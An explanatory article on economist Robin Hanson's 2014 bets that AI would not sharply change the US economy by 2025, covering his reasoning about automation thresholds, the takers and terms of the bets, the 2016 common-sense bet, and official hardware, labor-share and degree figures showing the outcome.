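# Robin Hanson's "AI Boom" Bets of 2014 and Their Outcome

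## Why Hanson expected automation to stay slow

In December 2014 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, offered to bet that artificial intelligence would not sharply change the US economy by 2025. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he offered bets on computer hardware's share of the economy, workers' share of income, and the number of students graduating in computing and engineering. By the start of 2025 neither hardware's share nor workers' share had come near the limits he set, and Hanson added a line to the post saying he had won.

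Hanson once believed press reports that AI was about to transform the economy, as he recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He read them in the early 1980s as a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where he also read about Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In 1984 he left Chicago with two master's degrees and moved to Silicon Valley to work on AI. He spent nine years in AI research before turning to economics.

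Hanson called computer hardware a strong complement to software, meaning that people want more of one when they use more of the other, as with printers and ink. If new programs were about to take over many jobs, firms would want far more software and would need more computers to run it. Computer makers' value added (their sales minus what they buy from other industries) should then climb as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), which is the sum of value added over all industries. If the machines also reduced employment, the labor share (the percentage of output that goes to workers as wages and benefits) should fall. Government agencies already tracked both numbers.

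### Alarm every few decades

Hanson gave his reasons a month before the offers, in a post called "This Time Isn't Different". The blog Afflictor reproduced its central passage in *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs*. Hanson argued that AI booms, periods when interest in AI, investment and expectations are unusually high, come every few decades. People see machines do something new, and many of them predict that mass unemployment is close. The mass unemployment doesn't happen, and machines keep displacing workers at what he called a "pretty slow & steady rate".

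In the podcast Hanson dated the earlier booms to the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1980s to 1990s, with the latest beginning in the 2010s. He also included the 1820s, when the Industrial Revolution made people worry that machines would take all the jobs. His signs of a boom were investment in AI firms, students moving into computer science, and excited or worried articles in the press. His list only roughly fits the thirty-year rhythm he described. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, he named only the 1930s, the 1960s to 1970s and the 1990s as earlier booms. The oldest episodes also predate AI as a field, so they are precedents for fear of machinery more than for AI research. A commenter on the November Overcoming Bias post thought such scares came about once a decade, usually in a downturn with high unemployment.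 If so, they may reflect unemployment as much as new machines.

David Brooks, a *New York Times* columnist, repeated the technology writer Kevin Kelly's argument that this AI boom was different because hardware was cheaper, algorithms were better and data was more plentiful. Hanson replied that all of this had also been true in most of the previous booms. Then Elon Musk warned of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most. Musk was talking about danger, not employment, but Hanson saw the warning as part of the same mood and quoted it at the top of his bet offers.

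Past false alarms justified only limited doubt about a coming revolution. Hanson said in the podcast that if earlier enthusiasts have been wrong five times, the chance that the current ones are right is "maybe no more than one in five", and that this could still be high enough to deserve attention. To doubt a revolution more strongly, he needed a reason why displacement would stay slow even while machines improved fast.

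### Even thresholds and clustered ones

Hanson expected automation to stay slow because he thought jobs differ widely in how good a machine must be to replace the person doing them. He supposed that these thresholds lie "somewhat evenly over many orders of magnitude" (factors of ten). A machine ten times better than today's might be able to take over one job, while other jobs might need a machine a thousand or a billion times better.

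Exponential progress raises machine ability by the same number of orders of magnitude in every period. If the ability that jobs require is spread evenly across orders of magnitude, machines overtake the same number of jobs in each period. For example, if machine ability grows tenfold every T years and the jobs span N orders of magnitude, machines displace 1/N of the original jobs every T years, or 1/(N × T) a year.

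An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. If the thresholds cover 20 orders of magnitude and machines' ability grows tenfold every five years, machines displace 5% of the original jobs in each five-year period, or 1% a year. After fifty years, they are ten billion times better than at the start and have displaced half the jobs.

The conclusion depends on job thresholds being spread evenly. The table compares that case with one in which half of all jobs have thresholds within the eighth order of magnitude and the other half are spread evenly across the remaining nineteen. The rate of progress is the same in both cases.

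| Years elapsed | Gain in machine ability | Jobs displaced, even thresholds | Jobs displaced, clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 times | 5% | 3% |
| 35 | 10 million times | 35% | 18% |
| 40 | 100 million times | 40% | 68% |
| 100 | 10^20 times | 100% | 100% |

For 35 years, the clustered economy automates more slowly than the even one. It then loses half of all its jobs within five years, which no one could have predicted from the earlier displacement figures.

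In his book *Rise of the Robots*, software engineer Martin Ford suggested that falling hardware prices could let computers displace jobs quickly once they reached the computing power that many jobs required. Hanson replied in a 2015 review of the book, *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, that computer prices had fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement had held fairly steady. This suggested to him that jobs differ greatly in the computing power they require and are spread rather evenly across that range. He saw no particular reason to think that "a big clump of displaceable jobs" lay just ahead.

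That is a fair inference about the thresholds machines have already passed, but it applies to those still ahead only if they follow the same pattern. They might not, because many office jobs could share one requirement, such as competent handling of ordinary language, and a single advance could then expose them all to automation at once. Hanson never ruled out such a cluster, but he disagreed with Ford about when it would come. In a 2011 comment on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, and that "we aren't close to that point now".

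A commenter on the November post offered a different explanation for the smooth record. Warehouse pickers, who collect the items for each order, spend about 80% of their time walking. A warehouse that buys robots to carry the shelves to the pickers can therefore do without about 80% of them at once. Each warehouse changes abruptly, but they switch one at a time, so the national figures move gradually. On this account, the steadiness comes from slow adoption and is little evidence of where the thresholds lie. It would last only as long as adoption stayed slow, and firms can adopt software faster than they can refit a warehouse.

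The argument also depends on progress keeping a constant pace. In the illustration, a tenfold gain every year instead of every five years would raise displacement from 1% of jobs a year to 5%. Hanson based his assumption of a constant pace on an informal survey in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in the past 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries. In the 2019 interview, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century off.

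He also thought AI was unlikely to arrive surprisingly early. He reasoned that if AI could arrive in one leap at any moment, with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year, which is high enough to worry about. But innovation mostly comes through many small improvements, so a field that is only halfway to its goal will almost certainly not reach it in the next five years. He saw AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as a large step but no larger than others in 70 years of computing. Machine abilities have since advanced much faster than his informants' answers implied. This weakens his timeline more than his account of jobs, because even very rapid improvement can cause only modest displacement if the thresholds for automating jobs are spread evenly and widely enough.

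### Large pipes and small pipes

By 2016 the excitement about AI centered on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, Hanson asked how much of the economy could use the machines, rather than how good they were. He compared two inventions in plumbing. One makes every kind of pipe cheaper, and its benefits could be comparable to everything people now spend on pipes. The other costs so much per meter that it makes sense only for the very largest pipes. It leads to spectacular demonstrations and press coverage, but its total benefit is limited because most of the value of pipes lies in small ones.

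Hanson likened deep learning to a technology for large pipes, because it did best with plentiful data and needed scarce specialists. He argued that most of the value in business prediction came instead from simple methods applied to small datasets. As evidence, he cited a computer scientist's remark, which he had shared in a popular tweet, that most firms wanting advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". (Linear regression is a standard statistical method that fits a straight line to past figures.) Hanson reported that people who saw such projects from the inside agreed almost universally. He had also heard that, where prediction mattered most, most attempts to use the new methods yielded less than the old ones would have. This is hearsay from practitioners, though they had no obvious reason to talk down their own field.

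He contrasted this with a famous 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson had already objected in his review of Ford that the figure rested mainly on Frey and Osborne's subjective labeling of 70 occupations as automatable or not. If the estimate were right, he now argued, the prediction industry would be growing extremely fast, new applications would be succeeding across many fields, and investors would have bid up the shares of the companies involved far more than they had.

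Self-driving cars would not meet Hanson's standard, because even displacing most drivers within a few decades would be within the historical range of job automation. About ten more occupations as large as driving would have to be automated in the same period to clearly exceed that range, and even that would fall short of half of all jobs in two decades. He concluded that the boom "must soon bust" insofar as it rested on hopes of automation on that scale.

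The analogy holds only while the technology is expensive, needs a lot of data and suits rare large problems. Deep learning in 2016 fitted that description reasonably well, but a chatbot can cheaply draft a letter or correct a spreadsheet, the kind of small everyday task where Hanson located most of the value. The bust did not come soon either. In the early 2020s, Hanson told the Future of Life Institute that the world was toward the tail end of the 2010s boom, "or after the peak at least", and the rush of money into language models that followed proved him wrong. Around the time the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, Hanson guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans* that emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

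### Two decades of job data

Hanson had no direct measurement to support his claim that displacement had been steady. He acknowledged this in the 2015 review, where he wished for a time series of the rates at which automation had displaced jobs and wrote that an unusually high and rising rate "would be an omen worth noticing". Four years later, he and Keller Scholl tried to produce something close to that series. By then, automation was a subject in national politics. At a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019, the moderator cited a study's estimate that automation could eliminate a quarter of American jobs in ten years, and six of the twelve candidates responded.

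Scholl and Hanson published "Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis" in *Economics Letters* in 2020. As Hanson explained in *Automation: So Far, Business As Usual*, they used 1,505 expert reports on the level of automation in 832 kinds of US job between 1999 and 2019, and reports on 153 other features of those jobs. They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new kind of technology should raise the overall level of automation, change which kinds of jobs were automated, and shift pay or employment where automation increased.

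They found none of these. The average reported level of automation did not change significantly over the two decades. Throughout that period, the same 25 ordinary job features explained more than half of the variation in how automated jobs were. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, a mark of old-fashioned mechanical automation. Forecasters' ratings of which jobs were vulnerable matched which jobs were already automated, but added nothing beyond what the 25 features explained. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or workers. Of six statistical terms that could have linked automation to changes in pay or employment, only one was significant, and it was associated with more employment.

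The most serious weakness is that experts' rating standards may drift, so that a workplace that looked highly automated in 1999 looks ordinary in 2019. Scholl and Hanson accepted that in that case automation "may have increased greatly" without showing in their data. There is some reason to suspect drift, because the ratings show no significant trend, while steady displacement, as Hanson describes it, should produce a gentle upward one. Job features also became more suitable for automation, by enough to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much jobs typically differ). Drift affects the result on which features predict automation less, because a general change in standards would not change how jobs rank. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson also accepted that narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, might show effects that vanish in the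 total.

The original data end in 2019, before language models came into wide use. On May 5, 2025, Hanson added to the same post that, according to Scholl, five more years of data "doesn't change the results much". He gave no figures, and those five years would cover only the first years of chatbots. Hanson's view of the job market later received some support from Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted this finding with chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings of a "white-collar bloodbath". Evenly spread thresholds would produce that result, but so would slow adoption or a cluster of jobs that machines have not yet reached.

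## The offers, the takers and the objections

In 2014 Hanson had no data series that tracked automation directly, so he bet on official figures that a wave of automation should change. In his 2015 review of Ford's book, he explained that he took betting odds seriously because they show what people believe when they have to back it with money. He also wanted prediction markets on automation, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price estimates the event's probability. He expected these estimates to be at least as reliable as those from any other public source.

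### What Hanson offered to bet on

The first offer concerned hardware, since a rush to automate should bring a rush to buy computers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US GDP, tracks the share of GDP that comes from US makers of computers and electronics (the hardware share). Hanson's Overcoming Bias post gave this share as 2.3% in 1997, 1.7% in 2003, 1.58% in 2008 and 1.56% in 2012. He bet that it would not rise above 5% by 2025. He would lose only if the share reversed a fifteen-year decline and more than tripled.

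Those readings also show a gap in the reasoning. Between 1997 and 2012, Americans bought far more computing power, yet the hardware share shrank by about a third. The share measures money, and computing power kept getting cheaper. If firms buy ten times as much of it at a tenth of the price, their spending stays the same. A surge in automation would therefore raise the share only if demand grew faster than prices fell. Imports are also a problem, because a US firm that buys servers made in Asia adds little to US manufacturers' value added. Hanson agreed that betting directly on demand for software, and on world figures, would be better, but wrote that "these stats seem hard to find".

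His second offer was about the labor share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put it at 58%, down from 64% a decade earlier, and Hanson bet that it would not fall below 40% by 2025. He called the recent fall a clear break with earlier trends, but he doubted that automation was the main cause and thought other causes might push the share down further. Ford did blame automation, although by Hanson's account he admitted that economists could reasonably point to demographics, regulation or changes in how firms organize work. When a reader asked Hanson for his own explanation, he replied that he had not blogged on the topic.

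Hanson would lose if the labor share fell below 40%. Another decade like the last would have taken it to 52%, so it would have had to fall about three times as fast to reach that level. However, he would have had to pay even if the drop had nothing to do with automation.

Later that day Hanson offered two more bets, both about students. The first was that computer science and engineering would not exceed 15% of US college majors by 2025. Their share had been 6.5% in 1970, between 9% and 10% in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and 7.9% in 2010. The second was that there would not be more than 200,000 computer science majors. That number had risen from 2,400 in 1970 to 15,000 in 1980 and 59,000 in 2003, but had fallen to 43,000 by 2010, out of 1.716 million graduates.

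The two education offers overlap. If the number of engineers and the total number of graduates had stayed at their 2010 levels, 200,000 computer science majors would have raised the combined share to about 17%, and Hanson would have lost both bets. These offers also measure something different from the first two, because students choose a subject partly on the job market they expect. An AI boom could therefore fill computer science courses even if AI later displaced few workers.

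| Subject of the offer | Figure Hanson cited | Hanson pays if, by 2025, it is | Odds | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware share | 1.56% (2012) | above 5% | 20-1 | 4.8% |
| Labor share | 58% (at the time) | below 40% | 12-1 | 7.7% |
| Computer science and engineering as a share of college majors | 7.9% (2010) | above 15% | 8-1 | 11.1% |
| Number of computer science majors | 43,000 (2010) | above 200,000 | 10-1 | 9.1% |

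None of the four offers concerned the jobs or pay of computer workers. The labor share covers all workers, and the education figures count students, many of whom go on to work in other fields.

### Reading the odds

At 20-to-1, Hanson risked $20 for every $1 the taker risked. Let p be the probability that the hardware share passes 5%. Hanson wins $1 with probability 1 − p and loses $20 with probability p, so his expected gain is (1 − p) − 20p, or 1 − 21p. Neither side expects to gain when this equals zero, so the break-even probability is 1/21, or about 4.8%. For odds of k-to-1 it is 1/(k + 1), which gives the other figures in the table.

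Someone who offers 20-1 to make money must think the event less than 4.8% likely, but the offer doesn't show how much less. Hanson might have put the chance at 4% or at one in a million and gladly made the same bet. For the same reason, his shorter odds on college majors don't prove that he thought a surge in majors more likely than a surge in hardware. He may have been more cautious about a series that had jumped before.

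Accepting a bet, by contrast, sets a lower limit on the taker's probability. Anyone who took the labor-share bet purely for profit must have thought the share had at least a 7.7% chance of falling below 40%. With $50 or $100 at stake, however, people may bet for fun or to put their opinion on record. A taker who doubted that he could collect from a stranger ten years later would need a higher probability to make the bet worthwhile. One who feared for his own job might accept a lower probability, since the bet would pay out when he needed the money.

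### Takers and loose terms

Chris Hallquist, a blogger, took the labor-share bet, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200. The hardware offer had no takers when Hanson published the post, but on December 9 he added that a Twitter user called @harryh had accepted it "for $50", without saying whose stake that was. In the 2015 review, Hanson gave his own stake as $1,000, so at 20-1 the $50 must have been @harryh's. Across the two bets, Hanson risked $2,200 to win $150. He recorded no takers for the education offers.

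A Twitter user called Sam (@sflicht) then offered up to five people the same hardware bet at 30-1, his $300 against their $10. The break-even probability at those odds is 3.2%. Sam's offer was better for anyone who expected a hardware surge, since $10 would win $300 from him and only $200 from Hanson. Hanson added the offer to the Overcoming Bias post and acknowledged that it was better than his own.

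Hanson left several terms open. "By 2025" could mean before that year began or before it ended. He claimed victory on January 1, 2025, so he evidently meant before it began, although no agency could yet have published figures for the whole of 2024. He also did not name a judge, or specify whether a single quarter above 5% would count or which edition of the figures to use if an agency later revised them. The limits were far from the current values, and these gaps would matter only if a figure came close to one of them.

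### Rival tests in the comments

A reader who signed as Mark called Hanson's tests flawed and proposed bets of his own. He predicted that the world economy would grow by more than 7% a year in the decade ending in 2030, and by more than 10% a year in the decade ending in 2040. At 7% a year, output nearly doubles in ten years. By Mark's count, the world economy had grown that fast only once, by 7.2% in 1964.

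He also expected computers to eliminate 90% of the work in three of the fifteen most common US occupations within 30 years. He predicted that by 2044 Walmart, Target, Kroger and Home Depot would have 90% fewer US stores, and UPS would have 90% fewer drivers.

Mark used these predictions to challenge Hanson's consistency. Hanson had written that nothing fundamental had changed since the earlier booms. Mark argued that, if so, Hanson had no reason to expect unprecedented events and should gladly give him very good odds against them. Hanson replied that he could not take Mark's word for what was unprecedented, and that he had cited historical statistics for his own offers. Mark then promised him $1,000 if he could name three of the fifteen most common jobs that had shrunk by 90% in any 30-year period because of computers. He also offered to pay $40 to a judge they both accepted. No bet seems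 to have resulted.

Mark's job predictions come closer than hardware sales to what people feared, but critics in the thread found two faults with his tests. The first was that the tests couldn't establish causation. The world economy might speed up because the poorest billion people industrialize, and nobody could verify that computers were responsible. Hanson's labor-share bet has the same weakness, but there the ambiguity could only hurt Hanson. The second was that the tests didn't separate the feared change from the normal upheaval in particular businesses. Netflix destroyed Blockbuster within a decade and digital cameras did the same to Kodak, and nobody called either one the end of work. Mark replied that making film or typewriters had never been among the most common occupations.

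A commenter then argued that Mark's tests missed the real disagreement, which was whether machines would replace people everywhere and leave most of them with no work. Both sides expected workers to change jobs and the economy to grow, the commenter said, so a bet should be about mass unemployment. Only Hanson's labor-share offer is related to that, and only loosely, since the labor share can fall while everyone has a job if pay grows more slowly than output. Hanson made no offer on the unemployment rate, although BLS publishes it every month.

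Mark and one of his critics also argued about whether faster machines would bring AI. Mark expected a $1,000 processor to perform a quadrillion operations a second in 2020 and a thousand times as many in 2030, and he could not believe that such speed would fail to produce something comparable to a human brain. His critic replied that the obstacle was software, and that even with a year of supercomputer time, nobody could produce a program capable of five minutes of intelligent conversation. Mark's forecast also matters for the hardware bet, because if $1,000 buys a thousand times more computing power each decade, firms could automate a great deal without spending more on machines. Hanson could then win his bet even if Mark's predictions came true.

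### The common-sense bet of 2016

Two years later Hanson bet on what machines could do, regardless of their effect on the economy. The bet arose from his review of *The Economic Singularity*, in which Calum Chace, a writer on AI, argued that within a few decades most people would be unable to work for money. Chace thought readers had to accept this as at least possible if they granted that machines can in principle do the tasks that make up our jobs, that they are approaching or overtaking humans at handling data, and that they are improving exponentially. Hanson asked why all three statements could not have been true for centuries, since steady exponential progress is compatible with a steady rate of displacement. A reader of the review thought the third premise meant little without a doubling time, noting that the S&P 500 share index had grown exponentially for more than a century at less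 than 10% a year.

Another reader argued that displacement could be faster this time because firms can copy software almost without limit and service jobs draw on more general skills than factory jobs do. A factory robot repeats one sequence of tasks in one setting, so the worker it displaces can learn a different sequence elsewhere. A program that could fully replace a paralegal could also do the other jobs that the paralegal might move to. In this way, many jobs could become automatable at the same threshold of software ability.

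The bet arose from a prediction that Chace quoted. In May 2015 Geoff Hinton, whose team had won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, said he expected machines to demonstrate common sense within a decade. Hanson offered 50-1 against "full human level common sense AI" in that time, with $5,000 of his money against $100 of Chace's. Chace accepted in the comments, remarking that Hanson was betting against Hinton's judgment, not Chace's. Hanson set the deadline at July 23, 2026, about fourteen months after Hinton's decade would end. He thought the answer would be clear enough for an honor system, but agreed when Chace suggested David Wood, chair of the London Futurists group, as an impartial judge.

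Chace confirmed the stakes, the deadline and the judge in *common-sense, Einstein*. He wrote that Hanson saw "no chance at all" of machines having common sense by then, which is a stronger claim than the odds imply. The break-even probability at 50-1 is 1 in 51, so Hanson only needed to think the chance was below about 2%.

The two men described the event differently. Chace doubted that anyone could define common sense precisely and did not try to negotiate a definition. He described it as a mental model of the world that lets one predict the results of actions, and borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London. If someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience, a person knows that people will raise their hands to protect themselves and that the chair will probably do some damage. Chace added that common sense falls far short of artificial general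 intelligence. Hanson's phrase, "full human level", is a stricter standard. A commenter noticed the difference at the time and added that even rudimentary common sense might let AI have a large effect on the economy.

Who gets the $5,000 could depend on the wording. Chatbots could predict the result of throwing the chair well before the deadline, so Chace has a strong case under his own description. Under Hanson's description, Wood would have to decide whether the mistakes that AI systems still make, including some that few adults would make, keep them below the full human level.

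Neither side appears to have announced a result by early December 2026, more than four months after the deadline. Chace's post gives none, and recent episode titles of the London Futurists podcast don't mention one. Wood and Chace have hosted that podcast together since August 2022, so the judge now has closer ties to one of the bettors than to the other.

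## What the official figures showed

Federal agencies publish the figures that decide the 2014 bets, so the bets needed no judge. Hanson was on the winning side of all four limits, including those in the two education offers that nobody took, though by very different margins.

| Measure | Hanson's figure in 2014 | Limit | Newest figure | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware share | 1.56% | 5% | 1.0% (2024) | None; it fell |
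| Labor share | 58% | 40% | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 29% |
| Computer science and engineering, share of bachelor's degrees | 7.9% | 15% | 12.4% (2021–22) | 63% |
| Computer science bachelor's degrees | 43,000 | 200,000 | 112,720 (2022–23) | 44% |

### Hardware: what US factories produced

Hanson's hardware numbers match official value added in computer and electronic products. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for that industry starts at $195.3 billion in 1997. Dividing the series by GDP reproduces his readings for 1997, 2003 and 2008. Only the 2012 figure has changed much, with later revisions lowering it from the 1.56% he gave to about 1.4%.

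In 2024 the industry's value added was $299.8 billion, or about 1.0% of GDP. Hanson would have lost only if it had reached nearly $1.5 trillion. The industry grew by 30% in dollars between 2014 and 2024, but GDP grew by about two-thirds, so its share of GDP kept shrinking.

US manufacturing of all durable goods, including cars, aircraft and machinery as well as computers, came to 5.3% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024, according to the official table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added*. Computers and electronics alone would have had to grow almost as large as that whole sector to reach 5%. Even in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, the hardware share was only about 2.2%.

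### Production and purchases

One reason the hardware share can stay low during an AI boom is that falling prices can offset rising quantities. If firms buy three times as many servers at 40% of the old price, for example, they spend only a fifth more. If GDP grows by two-thirds in the meantime, servers' share of it falls.

Between 2017 and 2021, falling prices hid a little of the growth in US computer and electronics production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*, which removes the effect of price changes, rose 21% for computers and electronics, while value added in dollars rose 16%. From 2021 to 2024, however, the quantity fell 4% and the dollar value rose 4%, so falling prices did not hide a surge in US production when chatbots took off.

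Imports are the other reason, and they matter more for those years. NCSES, the federal center for science and engineering statistics, put the US share of world semiconductor production at 19% in 2024, behind China at 30% and Taiwan at 23%. When an American company buys $1 billion of servers from a foreign factory, US investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, and the two cancel out in GDP.

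The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* shows the same gap. Final sales of computers took 0.01 percentage points off US growth in 2024 and added 0.01 in 2025, compared with at least 0.4 points in each year from 1995 to 1999. The agency subtracts imports from these sales, so a company could fill a data center with imported computers and barely affect the figure.

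A bet on purchases would have tested demand better, but Hanson would probably still have won it at the same limit and deadline. For him to lose, American buyers would have had to spend nearly $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2024, about 50% more than the $993 billion that NCSES estimates the country spent on research and development that year. For 2025 or 2026, the same limit would have required more than $1.5 trillion a year, and the result could depend on whether hardware included data center buildings, cooling and power supplies or only chips and servers.

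Purchases would also have needed a limit higher than 5% to make the bet equally hard. The price of a server includes the parts its maker bought from other firms, while value added leaves those out. Purchases would therefore have started above the 1.56% in Hanson's post, and a rise to 5% would have been less than the tripling he demanded.

Hanson had also wanted to bet on demand for software. The information sector in the official table on value added by industry is a rough substitute. It covers software publishing and data processing, but also telecommunications, broadcasting and film. The sector grew modestly, from 4.9% of GDP in 2013 to 5.4% in the second quarter of 2024. Imports are a much smaller problem here, because by NCSES's count the US produced 75% of the world's value added in software publishing in 2024. But the sector's figure leaves out software that banks, retailers and other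 firms write for themselves, and decline elsewhere in the sector could partly offset growth in software.

### Labor share: a record low, far above the limit

The labor share fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Fortune's *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*. It must therefore have been higher in late 2024, so Hanson's margin at the deadline was more than 13.8 percentage points.

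The labor share kept falling after he had won. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reported a new record low. The share probably reached another in the third quarter, when unit labor costs (what firms pay workers per unit of output) fell at an annual rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The labor share equals unit labor costs divided by the price of a unit of output, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than those costs. If prices rose at an annual rate of 2.5%, for example, the share would have fallen from 52.8% to about 52.4%.

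Workers' share of income fell 5.2 points, from the 58% that Hanson cited to 52.8%, but the bet required a fall of 18 points. The true fall may be even smaller, because revisions have probably lowered the 2014 figure too. Phillips (2026) showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the current figures have mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010.

Economists disagree about how much AI has to do with the fall. Phillips quoted Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that the return on capital had moved to a higher level after the pandemic. If the labor share fell for the same reason, the change began before chatbots were widely used, so AI cannot have started it. Phillips also reported that some researchers think AI is already holding down pay. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, listed early effects of AI as one possible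 reason output had grown faster than hours worked for several quarters, alongside efficiency gains and a better allocation of workers. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) linked heavy investment in AI to lower labor costs more directly, but the fact that both occurred in the same quarter is weak evidence that one caused the other.

Productivity gives some reason to doubt that AI was the main cause, at least through 2025. If machines had been rapidly taking over many jobs, output per hour should have grown unusually fast. It grew by 2.0% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but slightly below the 2.1% average since 1947.

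In the latest decline, the labor share fell 1.8 points in a year, from 54.6% in the second quarter of 2025 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Hanson would have lost if it had fallen that fast every year for ten years. If it kept falling at that pace, it would reach 40% in about 2033.

One year is a short period, though, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises these figures. Hiring Lab reported a labor share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but by August the figure for that quarter was 53.7%. The underlying data can change even more. The bureau first reported that unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.0% in the second quarter of 2025, and later that they fell at a rate of 2.9%. Part of the 1.8-point drop could come from comparing different editions of the data.

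### Degrees: closer than they looked

The education offers came closest to failing. NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, counted 108,503 bachelor's degrees in computer science and 141,422 in engineering in 2021–22. Together they made up 12.4% of the 2,015,035 bachelor's degrees awarded that year. The NCES engineering category also includes engineering technologies, construction trades and repair work. Hanson must have used the same grouping, because it reproduces his percentages for 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010.

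Those four readings, one per decade, missed a peak during the AI boom of the 1980s. In 1985–86, computer science and engineering accounted for 14.1% of bachelor's degrees, less than a percentage point below his limit of 15%. Computer science degrees then fell by 41% in five years, and by 1990–91 the combined share was back to 9.6%. The four readings therefore made 15% look much further outside past experience than it was.

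The last class to graduate before the deadline finished in 2023–24, but the degree data in NCES's *Report on the Condition of Education 2025*, published in April 2026, ended with 2022–23. Other counts make it very unlikely that either limit was crossed. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects records from colleges, counted 51,696 graduates with a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23. The number would have had to rise 77% in one year to pass 200,000. NCSES reported only that such degrees more than doubled between 2014 and 2024.

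The 15% limit was less likely to be reached than the 12.4% figure might suggest. NCES counted about 1.97 million bachelor's degrees in 2022–23, and 15% of that is about 295,000. To reach that total with 112,720 degrees in computer science, colleges would have had to award about 182,000 in engineering, 29% more than the year before. Engineering degrees had fallen in each of the two previous years.

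The result depends on counting only bachelor's degrees, as Hanson's figures did. Adding master's and doctoral degrees in computer science would have raised the 2021–22 total to 162,631. Master's degrees in the field grew faster, more than tripling between 2014 and 2024, according to NCSES. A bet on degrees at all levels would therefore have been much closer.

The surge may now be ending. University computing departments that responded to the Computing Research Association's annual survey awarded 12.8% more computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025 than the year before, but the number of new majors fell by 12.9%. Most 2025 graduates had chosen their subject several years earlier, so degree counts should level off and then decline.

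### Claiming the win

On January 1, 2025, Hanson added a note to his Overcoming Bias post: "I've won the bet, but Chris Hallquist is nowhere to be found." Hallquist had taken the labor-share bet and owed him $100. Hanson did not mention @harryh, who owed him $50 on the hardware bet, and there is no public record that either of them paid.

The risk of not being paid affects what the odds imply about Hanson's beliefs. He staked $1,200 against Hallquist's $100, so he would break even if the labor share had a 7.7% chance of falling below 40%. If, for example, he had expected only a 50% chance of being paid after a win, the $100 would have been worth $50 to him, and the break-even probability would have dropped to 4% (50/1,250). To expect a profit, he would then have had to be more confident of winning than the published odds suggest. The two sides could have avoided the problem by leaving their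 stakes with a third party.

### How much a win shows

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how much the two sides' predictions differed. Suppose a believer in rapid automation gave one of the limits a 50% chance of being crossed, and Hanson gave it 2%. The believer then gave it a 50% chance of staying uncrossed, and Hanson gave it 98%. Because the limit stayed uncrossed, the result favors Hanson's view by about 2 to 1. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Hanson's view about a 66% chance of being right.

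If the believer had given the limit only a 10% chance of being crossed, the ratio would be 98 to 90, or about 1.09 to 1, and the same observer would move only from 50% to 52%. Accepting the bet does not show that the takers were more confident than that, since at 20-1 a bettor needs only a little over a 4.8% chance of winning to expect a profit.

The hardware limit was probably of this kind. Someone could have expected AI to transform the economy without expecting US computer makers to grow almost as large as all durable-goods manufacturing, especially if the machines were likely to come from Asia. A fall of 18 points in the labor share was also an extreme prediction, since the share had fallen only six points in the previous decade. The 15% limit on degrees was more plausible, and a believer might well have given it a substantial chance, but it tested students' interest in computing more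 than it tested automation.

The odds from the two bets also can't simply be multiplied together, because the bets may not be independent. Two independent results that each favored Hanson by 2 to 1 would together favor him by 4 to 1. But if a believer saw a 50% chance of an automation boom that would push both hardware and the labor share past their limits, and otherwise expected neither to cross, then once the first limit held, the believer would expect the second to hold too. The combined evidence would still favor Hanson by only about 2 to 1.

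A loss would have been much stronger evidence. With the same illustrative probabilities, crossing a limit would have favored the believer by 50 to 2, or 25 to 1.

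## Computer workers' share of jobs and pay

Hanson expected a wave of automation to raise sales of computers, because software needs machines to run on. Software also needs people to write it, adapt it to each firm and maintain it, so if programs were taking over many jobs, one might expect firms to hire more computer workers, pay them more, or both. Hanson's 2014 offers did not cover these workers' jobs or pay.

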